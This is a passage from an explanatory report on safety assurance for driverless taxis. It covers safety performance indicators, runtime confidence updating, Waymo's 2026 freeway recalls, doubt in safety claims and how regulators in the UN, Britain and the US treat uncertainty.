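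The ranking depends on these assumptions too. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longest mainly because the analyst must make two judgements about each of the 132 items of evidence, whether to accept it and how sure they are, and the model allows five minutes for each judgement. An analyst who had just spent five minutes on the first might need only 30 seconds for the second, which would cut the total to about 16 hours. Diemert and Weber designed Certus, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

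Even 26 hours is short compared with the nearly four years spent on the Nimrod safety case, although a taxi's developers would have to repeat part of the work whenever the software or the evidence changed. Five minutes also seems short for deciding how well a set of test images represents a city. In the recall example, 1% doubt about that question alone was enough to push the lower bound below the target, so an analyst who rushed the judgement could easily get the wrong answer.

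## Revising the safety case while the system is in use

A taxi company gathers most of its safety evidence before approval, but the taxi may then drive for years while street conditions become less like those in the tests and software updates change the taxi. A safety case that was sound at approval can therefore become unsound even if its text stays the same.

Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge warn in *A Vision for the Dynamic Safety Assurance of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* that a static assurance case may become obsolete or inaccurate after deployment. In a dynamic safety case, an idea Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli set out in 2015, developers link claims to data from operation and decide in advance how to respond if the data contradict a claim. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019), in *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, proposed using machine learning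 to supply some of the evidence, so that the case could reflect changes in the system's behaviour.

It is less clear how much of this a machine should do by itself. Belle and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over, or search for more evidence with its sensors, when its level of assurance falls below a set threshold. Onboard monitors already do something similar. They also suggest that software could write new claims during operation, perhaps with the help of language models. This is harder to accept, because the car would rely on claims that no independent assessor had examined.

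### Safety performance indicators

Safety cases usually link claims to live data through safety performance indicators (SPIs), a concept from UL 4600. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, and violating that threshold counts against a specific claim in the safety case. Lagging SPIs measure harm or failure that has already happened, such as collisions per million kilometres, while leading SPIs measure warning signs, such as how often a detector reports low confidence.

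A leading SPI for the driverless taxi might look like this:

| Part of the SPI | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim attacked | G2: the detector finds pedestrians at crossings from 50 metres away. |
| Metric | The number of pedestrians, in every 10,000 encounters, whom the detector first finds at less than 50 metres although the laser scanner had a clear view of them from further away. |
| Threshold | No more than 10, which matches the tolerable failure rate of one in a thousand. |
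| Response | Treat G2 as unsupported. Limit the taxis to 29 km/h near crossings, so that they can stop within 10 metres, until the developers have found the cause. |

In the earlier test, the detector missed 6 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters. If that is its true rate and misses are independent, the number of misses will exceed the threshold by chance in about 4% of windows. If low sun raises the rate to 22 in 10,000, misses will exceed the threshold in more than 99% of windows. The SPI would therefore be a good way to detect that the test had the wrong mix of light. One taxi with 20 encounters a day would take 500 days to fill a window, but a fleet of 500 would fill one every day.

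A lagging SPI for collisions would react far more slowly, since even human drivers in the German example go 3.85 million km between collisions. But a leading SPI is useful only if the warning sign it tracks is connected with harm. Developers need both. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) recommend attaching them to separate subclaims to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

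### Updating confidence in a cone detector

If an SPI can only refute a claim, months of good performance add nothing to the safety case. Herd and Heinemann want SPI data to raise confidence in a claim as well as lower it. They demonstrate their method on a simulated car that must recognise motorway construction sites, using a neural network to detect the traffic cones.

Herd and Heinemann start with a test at design time, in which the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Subjective logic converts these counts into a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be imperfect.

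While the car drives, a monitor calculates what share of the cones within a set distance the network has missed in each camera image. If the share is 0.5 or more, the image counts as a violation. After every ten images, the monitor converts the count into an opinion about whether the SPI holds. Ten images without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten are violations, belief is 0.58, disbelief 0.25 and uncertainty 0.17.

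The method then updates the opinion about the network in two steps. It first fuses the old opinion with the new one, which has the same effect as adding the new counts to the old. It then applies a penalty by moving some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the SPI. In the simplest version, the share it moves equals that disbelief:

new belief = fused belief × (1 − disbelief in the SPI)

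new disbelief = fused disbelief + fused belief × disbelief in the SPI

Uncertainty stays as it was after the first step. The following table shows this version applied to the original test result, without the added uncertainty, so belief starts at 0.9558.

| Next ten images | Belief after adding the counts | Belief after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No violations | 0.9560 | 0.9560 |
| One violation | 0.9555 | 0.8759 |
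| Three violations | 0.9547 | 0.7160 |

Adding the counts alone would barely change belief, because ten images are few compared with 2,440 test results. The penalty makes a violation visible immediately.

Herd and Heinemann ran the method in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the network got several cones wrong, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the SPI dropped, belief in the claim dropped with it, and both then recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, the opinion about the network was more certain than at the start but less favourable. On a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left some uncertainty, because the monitor had gathered too little evidence. These results show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but not whether a car with higher calculated confidence is safer.

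### How far to trust the updated figure

The penalty deliberately departs from Bayesian updating, in which a violation would count only as one more failure. Herd and Heinemann argue that a violation may mean the claim is invalid and so calls for prompt action, whereas an absence of violations is only weak evidence that builds up over time. Denney and Pai published a Bayesian alternative in 2024, which Herd and Heinemann regard as complementary to their own method.

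The departure changes what the figure means. Suppose one image in every ten is a violation. Under the simple version of the rule, the penalty cuts belief by a twelfth after each window, while the nine good images add very little. After 30 windows, belief would be about 0.10, although the SPI had held in 90% of the images. That may be a reasonable alarm, and a company could use the figure to decide when to investigate. But it shouldn't use the figure to calculate expected accidents, because the figure is neither the network's success rate nor a sensible probability that the network will handle the next image. To prevent the system from switching back and forth, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a minimum time or number of observations.

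The method also assumes that the windows are independent. At 30 images a second, a window lasts a third of a second, and the next one usually shows the same cones in the same light. After the window with three violations in the table, it would take about 13,300 images without a violation for belief to return to its original level. The car could collect those in seven and a half minutes in a traffic jam beside a single row of cones. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge the problem and plan to model the correlation between windows.

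The most serious difficulty is that the monitor needs the true number of cones. A simulator supplies this, but a car on the road has no record of a cone it has missed. Herd and Heinemann accept that the method depends heavily on accurate runtime data, but leave this problem largely open. A real car could use later images, so that a cone first seen at 15 metres would count as a miss at 50. It could also compare the camera with the laser scanner, or send recordings to people for labelling. None of these methods would catch every miss, because a cone that the car never detects and nobody labels would be left out of the count.

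Two details of the monitor would also make the figure too optimistic. First, an image without cones counts as a success, so driving along an empty motorway would raise confidence in the cone detector unless someone switched the monitor off there. Second, a network that missed four out of ten cones in every image would never reach the failure threshold of 0.5, so confidence in its performance would rise even though its recall had fallen to 60%. Developers could fix both problems by skipping images without cones and counting cones instead of images.

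### Finding the claims to watch

Herd and Heinemann begin with an existing SPI. In 2023, Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy of the University of York proposed a way to choose one. As Herd and Heinemann describe it, analysts go through the safety argument and identify challenges that could arise in operation. They link each challenge to the claim it would cast doubt on, and specify what counter-evidence to monitor and what should trigger a response. The places in the argument where such challenges apply are called operational claim points. They are a counterpart to assurance claim points, which mark where an argument needs a confidence argument.

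For the taxi, an analyst would soon reach A1, the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crossings. The challenge is that people cross elsewhere, and the counter-evidence is the number of people the taxi detects in the road away from crossings. If the trigger were one such person per 1,000 km, it would be met on the first day in most cities. The analyst would learn that A1 was false, but could have learned this before deployment by watching pedestrians on a street.

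York's approach can reveal a claim that nobody is monitoring, which a formula for updating confidence cannot do, but it doesn't calculate how much a challenge should reduce confidence. The monitors can also fail, and in 2024 Daniel Ratiu and colleagues proposed "meta-SPIs" to check the SPIs themselves. For example, a sudden fall in late detections might mean that the detector had improved, or that the laser scanner had stopped recording.

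*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what happens after the alarm. Its framework covers design, operation and later changes to the system. Developers label the goals in a GSN diagram with the condition to monitor, the lowest acceptable confidence (0.95, for example) and the cost of producing the evidence again. If the condition fails or confidence falls below the minimum, the goal is reopened. Analysts then classify the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, and decide whether each needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review.

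Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation exceeds one limit and halts when it exceeds a higher one. Model-checking software examines every state that a mathematical model of the robot can reach, which testing can't do. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a program repeats some of the checks and regenerates the corresponding part of the safety argument. The researchers have built only this design phase. Monitoring and the handling of later changes are still planned, and engineers must add the labels by hand.

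Automatic regeneration saves work and avoids copying errors, but it also carries any mistake in a property into the safety case. For example, one property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower "Caution" mode. The published formula holds if the robot is in warning-level radiation and in Caution mode at the same time even once, so a robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy it.

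### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway driving in the United States in 2026 shows how field data can overturn an assumption and then its correction. Waymo had begun driving on freeways only the year before, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo reported the early events to the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

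| Date in 2026 | Event | Waymo's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. | It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the taxis' awareness of closures and their response to them. |
| 18 May | Seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. | It restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall and updated the software. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June. |
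| 1 October to 6 November | Taxis entered closed lanes eight times. | It updated the software on 6 November. |
| 9 November | Three more taxis entered closed lanes. | It stopped all freeway driving and filed a new recall. |

Waymo's full safety case is not public, so the claims behind these decisions have to be inferred. After April, Waymo seems to have assumed that the taxis would stay out of construction zones if they had more information about closures. The May events had a different cause. According to NHTSA, the taxis failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June software was supposed to correct this and to slow a taxi that might already be inside a construction zone.

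The autumn events contradicted the claim that the correction was sufficient. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the new recall notice, which says the update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days after the update, three more taxis drove into closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that keeping them off freeways is the interim remedy while Waymo works on a permanent one.

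Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events, so neither a lagging SPI for injuries nor Waymo's very good injury record would have revealed the problem. The number of entries into closed lanes was in effect a leading SPI, and it showed the problem before anyone was hurt.

The dates also show why it is risky to treat violations as independent. At least 15 of the 24 entries happened on three days. Taxis with the same software that meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, so a fleet can go for weeks without a violation and then have seven in a day. Weeks without a violation are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same number of kilometres would be if violations were independent.

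Narrowing the ODD is often the fastest response, because the company can do it before it understands the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo did this after an empty taxi encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The software could slow a taxi for standing water but then let it drive in. Waymo's interim measures included tighter weather limits and changes to its maps. In the safety case, this means rewriting the context C1 so that the claim no longer covers the dangerous situation, although detecting a flooded road at night is often harder than excluding flooded roads in writing.

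Developers discover some problems with a safety case only after an accident. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another about police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a taxi followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A company is unlikely to have an SPI for this situation before it happens. Developers therefore also have to read reports of individual incidents and identify which claims each one contradicts, including claims nobody had written down.

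### When the software changes

A software update can repair one claim but weaken the evidence for others. If the taxi company changes only the braking software, it has to repeat the braking trials for G3, but the video tests for G2 may still be valid. If it retrains the detector, the old video results came from a different network. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey by Carmen Cârlan and Barbara Gallina, which found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone, and that analyses of a change's impact tend to be too pessimistic. Overestimating the impact is safer than underestimating it, but a company that must redo everything after each small update has a reason to delay updates that would make the taxi safer.

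Subjective logic lets developers discount old evidence without discarding it. Suppose the company retrains the cone detector slightly and has 99% belief that the 2,440 old test results still apply, with the other 1% uncommitted. The old results would then be worth only about 183 new ones. Herd and Heinemann suggest a similar discount for evidence as it ages, so that uncertainty grows until new data arrive. They leave the size of the discount to future work. Developers would have to judge it from what has changed, because the old data cannot settle it.

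An update meant to fix a hazard also needs evidence that it worked. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its taxis could stop for a school bus and then move off while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The remedy was a software update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

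An SPI for passing stopped school buses could test such a remedy fairly quickly. By the formula for a record without failures, about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the taxis pass no more than one stopped bus in a thousand. If each taxi in a fleet of 3,000 met one stopped bus a week, the fleet would reach that number in a week, though encounters on the same few streets would count for less because they are not fully independent.

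## What a claim of safety asserts when doubt remains

Suppose that a company runs its taxis' driving software for 30 million hours in a simulator without a serious accident. It then tells the regulator that the taxis will have fewer than one serious accident in ten million hours of driving. The regulator could take this in three ways:

- "The accident rate is below one in ten million hours."
- "We are 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million hours."
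- "We are confident that the argument for this figure is sound."

The taxis have an actual accident rate, but nobody knows it yet. The 95% figure comes from the formula for a record without accidents and applies only to the simulator. If the simulator contains no overturned lorries, the inference from the simulator to the street may be unsound, however good the statistics are.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to judge how likely a safety system was to fail when needed. Three had serious doubts and gave very high probabilities of failure. The other nine were about 90% confident that the probability was below one in 100, but their judgements implied an average probability of about one in 100. A small chance that the system is much worse than it seems can raise the average that much.

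A company can also make a weaker claim so that it has a stronger argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes how developers could claim that their system poses no risk, or make a weaker claim about probabilities and have more confidence in the argument for it. The taxi company might find "one in a million hours" much easier to defend than "one in ten million". A regulator who compared only the claimed rates would favour the company that claimed the lowest one, even if its argument was weaker.

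### How a 1% doubt dominates the risk

The two kinds of uncertainty combine in a single expected accident rate. Suppose that the accident rate is one in ten million hours if the company's argument is sound and one in ten thousand if it is not, and that there is a 1% chance that it is unsound:

expected rate = 0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000011 per hour

The expected accident rate is about one in 910,000 hours, eleven times the claimed rate of one in 10 million, and 91% of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is unsound. If the company improved its claim to one in 100 million hours, the expected rate would fall by only 8%. Halving the chance that the argument is unsound would reduce it by 45%.

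In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied the same calculation to global catastrophes. A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. They argue that doubt is more likely to raise an extremely low estimate than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher.

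Lorenzo Strigini applied the point to safety approval in a talk to IFIP Working Group 10.4 on dependable computing, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023). Regulators approve airliners after very careful demonstrations of safety, but a few of these demonstrations, such as the one for the Boeing 737 MAX, turn out to be wrong. If a demonstration has a 90% chance of being right, and nobody knows how dangerous the aircraft is in the other 10% of cases, the risk per flight could be as high as one in ten.

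Bishop and colleagues suggest why people leave this doubt out. Treating a verified claim as true is simpler, and there are commercial and political pressures to do so. Many people can also accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents but are uneasy about being uncertain of that probability.

One remedy is a "backup" claim, which *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes as a more modest claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. The taxi company might argue from low speeds and a separate braking system that the rate is at most one in a million hours, whatever the simulator has missed. If the backup claim were certain, the expected rate would be only 9% above the claimed one. With 90% confidence in the backup claim, the expected rate would be about twice the claimed rate, compared with eleven times without a backup. *Doubt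 in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) likewise finds that evidence for even modest safety can improve what developers can claim during early operation.

Driving without accidents also lowers the worst-case estimate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system with 80% confidence in a failure probability of one in 100,000 per mission. About 1,000 missions without an accident would bring the worst-case estimate down to one in 10,000. In the taxi example, 50,000 hours without a serious accident would bring the expected rate down to at most 1.7 times the claimed one, even under the least favourable assumption about an unsound argument. A fleet of 500 taxis driving 20 hours a day could complete those hours in five days, though five days in June would provide little evidence of how the taxis cope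 with snow.

### Whether anyone can measure the 1%

Nobody can measure the 1% doubt directly, and the result depends heavily on it. With a doubt of 0.1%, the expected rate is twice the claimed one, and with 10% it is about 100 times as high. The rate assumed if the argument is unsound, one in ten thousand hours, is just as hard to establish. Critics can fairly say that the formula replaces a carefully supported figure with one that depends on two guesses.

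Track records give a rough idea of how often safety claims are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedical papers are not safety cases, however. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly.

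Aviation's good record might not apply to autonomous taxis. The sociologist John Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle, and that they work in practice for reasons highly specific to aviation.

Leaving the doubt out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly a worse one. The regulator doesn't need an exact figure either. With the rates above, about 0.1% doubt about the argument adds as much risk as the claimed rate itself. The regulator therefore only has to ask whether anyone could be 99.9% sure of the argument for a new kind of vehicle. If not, the claimed rate underestimates the risk, although the formula can't provide a reliable replacement.

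### Knowing that a system is safe

If doubt always remains, it may seem that a company can only believe its taxis are safe. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that it can know this, in the ordinary sense in which people know things they might be wrong about. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety claim describes a fact. People make value judgements when they decide what counts as "safe enough", but whether a system meets that threshold is a factual matter.
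2. Someone knows a fact if they believe it, it is true, and their belief is justified. The justification has to come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, which rules out lucky guesses.
3. A good safety case provides this justification through its argument and evidence.
4. The argument in a safety case is informal, so it supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Varied environments and opaque neural networks make a guarantee impossible anyway.

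Some researchers conclude that a safety claim backed by a good safety case expresses "fallible knowledge". The speaker claims to know that the system is acceptably safe and accepts that this could turn out to be false.

The premise that safety claims are factual holds only if the threshold specifies how much confidence is required. Otherwise, deciding that the evidence is sufficient is another value judgement. Kaas and Habli acknowledge that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets a requirement. The premise that a safety case justifies belief is also open to doubt, because it holds only if the process of making safety cases is reliable. In 2020, Habli and two colleagues admitted that the evidence for the value of safety cases was poor.

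### A justified claim that proved false

An aircraft accident tests this account. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of the fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains that engineers had good reasons for believing any tear would stay within a safe limit of 40 inches. They had driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the damage had stayed within the limit. They had also pressurised and depressurised a section 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without producing major cracks.

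But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had imperfect bonding and flew in Hawaii's salty air. Tiny cracks along a line of rivets joined into one too long for the safety design to contain.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning an accident caused by a false assumption that engineers had reasonable grounds to believe. By Kaas and Habli's definition, the engineers had at most a justified belief that the fuselage was safe, because nobody can know something false. Before the accident, they could not tell whether they had knowledge or only a justified belief. A regulator can check the justification for a company's claim, for example by asking how closely the tests resemble real use, but can't check whether the claim is knowledge.

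Whether the belief was justified depends on how one describes the process that produced it. Laboratory testing had served aviation well, but tests on new fuselages were not a reliable guide to old, corroded ones. Downer accepts that other readings of the accident are possible, and the official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance. Downer also foresees that companies may use the idea of epistemic accidents to deny blame. A company has a better excuse if it stated the assumption openly and looked for reasons it might be false.

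Downer argues that epistemic accidents are more likely with innovative technology and tend to recur until engineers learn from them. Driverless taxis are new, and any flaw in their software is present in every taxi that runs it.

### What a speaker owes the listener

Kaas and Habli also ask how a speaker should communicate fallible knowledge, using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. Under these maxims, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), and say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality). What they say should be relevant (relation), and clear, brief and orderly (manner).

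A company that gives only the claimed rate can break two of these maxims. If its evidence supports only 95% confidence in the simulator, then saying "the rate is below one in ten million hours" goes beyond the evidence and breaks the maxim of quality. Even if the statement is true, it can break the maxim of quantity by leaving out the argument's weaknesses. A listener who expects cooperation will assume that the company has mentioned anything important, and will take its silence about weaknesses to mean that there are none.

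Kaas and Habli imagine conversations about a system that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. A regulator asks whether a version without data on ethnicity, gender and age would perform differently. The developer admits that nobody has trained one, but gives a reason to think that leaving out the data would not remove the risk of bias. This is a good answer because the regulator learns what the developer has not tested.

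Kaas and Habli's example with a patient is less convincing. The patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will be right. The clinician says there are always risks, explains that the system only assists, and expresses confidence that it will predict correctly. Kaas and Habli consider this sufficient for a patient without a technical background. But the patient asked for grounds, and the clinician never mentions how often the system is wrong, which would take one short sentence. Kaas and Habli also judge an exchange partly by how efficiently it persuades the listener of a justified claim, which Kaas and Habli assume is true. A real speaker cannot assume the claim is true, so a better test is whether the listener ends up with about as much confidence as the evidence supports.

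### How rules for accepting risk treat doubt

A regulator also needs a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The following table compares four common ones.

| Rule | When the risk is acceptable | How doubt about the argument can count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. | As something to reduce, if the regulator treats more evidence as a safety measure |
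| At least as good as existing systems | The new system is no more dangerous than a comparable one. | Only if the estimated risk includes it |
| Positive risk balance | Automated vehicles prevent more harm than they cause. | Only if the estimated harm includes it |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | The remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards. | As part of what is "reasonable", at a level that someone still has to set |

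When a rule compares a system's accident rate with that of human drivers, whether the system passes can depend on whether its rate includes doubt. Suppose that human drivers have one serious accident in two million hours. The taxi's claimed rate is five times better than theirs, but its expected rate, which includes the doubt, is one in 910,000 hours, more than twice as bad as theirs.

Betschinske and colleagues explain that an example in ISO 21448 allows for a safety factor, which makes the acceptance criterion stricter than the human benchmark. The factor protects against small errors in the figures, but not against an unsound argument. A factor of ten would tighten the criterion from one in two million hours to one in 20 million. If the company lowered its claimed rate to match, the expected rate would fall by less than 5%.

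ALARP can account for doubt more directly. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a study of computers in the British nuclear industry recommended a companion rule, ACARP, under which developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in a claim. Regulators had not adopted it by 2007. ALARP also requires developers to consider alternatives. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) discusses remotely driven cars that brake suddenly when they lose their connection. Under ALARP, the safety case would have to show why other responses were not reasonably practicable. Under a positive risk balance, the cars could fail the test because the sudden braking would cause more rear-end collisions.

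"Absence of unreasonable risk" is the least precise of these rules. *What's Really Different with AI?* quotes the requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable according to "valid societal or moral concepts". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 rules for automated driving both use this idea of safety, with human driving as the baseline. It also finds that how developers should deal with anything beyond accident statistics remains unclear. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) addresses doubt explicitly by calling for "sufficient confidence" that unknown scenarios will not lead to a violation of the acceptance criteria. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and it should not be only the company that wants approval.

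When a rule does not account for doubt, the people exposed to the system bear extra risk they haven't agreed to. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that whether a remaining risk is justified depends on its size and on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. In the taxi example, the regulator accepts the risk, the company profits, and pedestrians may be hit.

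The average also doesn't show how the harm would occur. The expected number of serious accidents over ten million hours is eleven, but there is a 99% chance of a rate that would give about one and a 1% chance of a rate that would give about a thousand if the fleet kept driving. The company or regulator would stop the taxis long before then, so the victims would mostly be people who met them early. Bishop and colleagues approve of introducing new systems in small numbers, which limits how many people a hidden flaw can hurt. Pedestrians in the first city would still bear most of the risk, and passengers in later cities would benefit from what the company learned there.

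## Presenting uncertainty to regulators

A regulator that accepts a risk on behalf of pedestrians can weigh only the uncertainties it knows about. New rules will let regulators in many countries see the safety case for an automated vehicle, but mostly leave companies to decide how to describe what they don't know.

### What the rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries voted for identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a vehicle approved in one member country in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this mutual recognition.

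The rules are not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. To block the regulation, more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) would have to object. Countries in the 1998 agreement decide for themselves how much of the text to adopt. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

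The UN rules require a manufacturer to submit a safety case in which it argues that its system is free from unreasonable risk, to run a safety management system with periodic independent audits, and to monitor its vehicles after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that commented on the draft, describes three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant occurrences, and periodic reports on wider trends.

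The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but they set no numerical limit on risk, such as a maximum accident rate, and don't specify how confident a manufacturer must be in its rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who presented the drafts said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

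Regulators have been more specific about the uncertainty of simulations. An amendment proposed two weeks before the UN vote would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A draft EU approval form from the European Commission (2021) had an entry for "Uncertainty of the results". GlobalAutoRegs also lists uncertainties and safety margins as an open issue in separate UN talks about replacing some physical tests with virtual ones. Simulators are a sensible place to start because engineers can compare a simulated braking distance with a real one. But a manufacturer could describe its simulator's limits perfectly and still fail to consider a hazard, such as a pedestrian who steps out late.

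Britain is preparing its own principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The transport secretary must have particular regard to them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten, such as adapting to road and weather conditions and interacting safely with emergency services. None calls for companies to state their uncertainty, but the tenth addresses one cause of the assurance gap. Under it, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and the drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The safety case is part of a separate process, approval under the UN regulation.

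The department decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early British deployments will be too small to show whether a company has met it. This objection is fair, since a pilot of 100 taxis, each driving 200 km a day, would need about 19 months without a collision to show that it matched the German drivers in the earlier example. But it is also a good reason to ask for an interval, which would let the minister see how little the pilot had shown. After two million kilometres without a collision, for example, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that its taxis have no more than one collision per 670,000 km.

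The consultation paper reports, without giving the uncertainty, that Waymo's fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. At the human rate implied by Waymo's later figures, that is about two crashes where human drivers would have had 12. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly 40% to 98%. The result still favours Waymo, but quoting 85% alone makes it look far more precise than it is. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology trade body, supports the draft principles but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

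In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly intervenes afterwards. It does not require a safety case. A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes, and NHTSA is renewing it in a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA is also planning tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). A test with a clear pass mark can establish compliance, but passing it does not make it certain that the vehicle is safe. If a taxi stops for a dummy pedestrian in all 50 runs of a track test, its true failure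 rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence, even on that track. A list of potential chapters for NHTSA's voluntary guidance, published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes one on safety cases.

California goes further than the federal government. A company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend them, and must report collisions to the department. In 2025 the department proposed that applicants also submit a safety case.

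| Rules | Safety case | Audit | Monitoring and reports | Statement of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN rules, expected to take effect in January 2027 | Required | Required for the safety management system | Both required | No set confidence level for the safety case |
| British draft principles | Required through UN approval | Required through UN approval | As under the UN rules, plus a yearly government report on the whole fleet | Not requested in the principles |
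| US federal rules | Not required | Not required | Reports of certain crashes | Not requested |

### Six ways to show a doubt

Suppose the taxi company has two doubts to report. It doubts the taxi's behaviour because the detector missed four of 100 pedestrians in low sun. It also doubts the argument for the taxi's safety, because the people who labelled the test video may have overlooked pedestrians in deep shadow.

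A statistical interval works well for presenting the uncertainty about low sun. The 95% interval for the miss rate in low sun is about 1% to 10%. If low sun accounts for 5% of encounters, the overall failure rate is between 0.7 and 5 in a thousand, compared with a limit of one in a thousand. An assessor can easily see that the company has too few tests and probably has a problem. But the calculation assumes that the labels are right, so intervals of this kind don't include uncertainty about the labels. A company could submit many such intervals and appear thorough without ever mentioning the labels.

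Verbal confidence levels can express both doubts. The company might have "very low" confidence that the detector is good enough in low sun and "moderate" confidence in the labels. These levels are quick to read, but the assessor and the company may understand "moderate" differently, and the word doesn't show what evidence would raise the confidence to "high".

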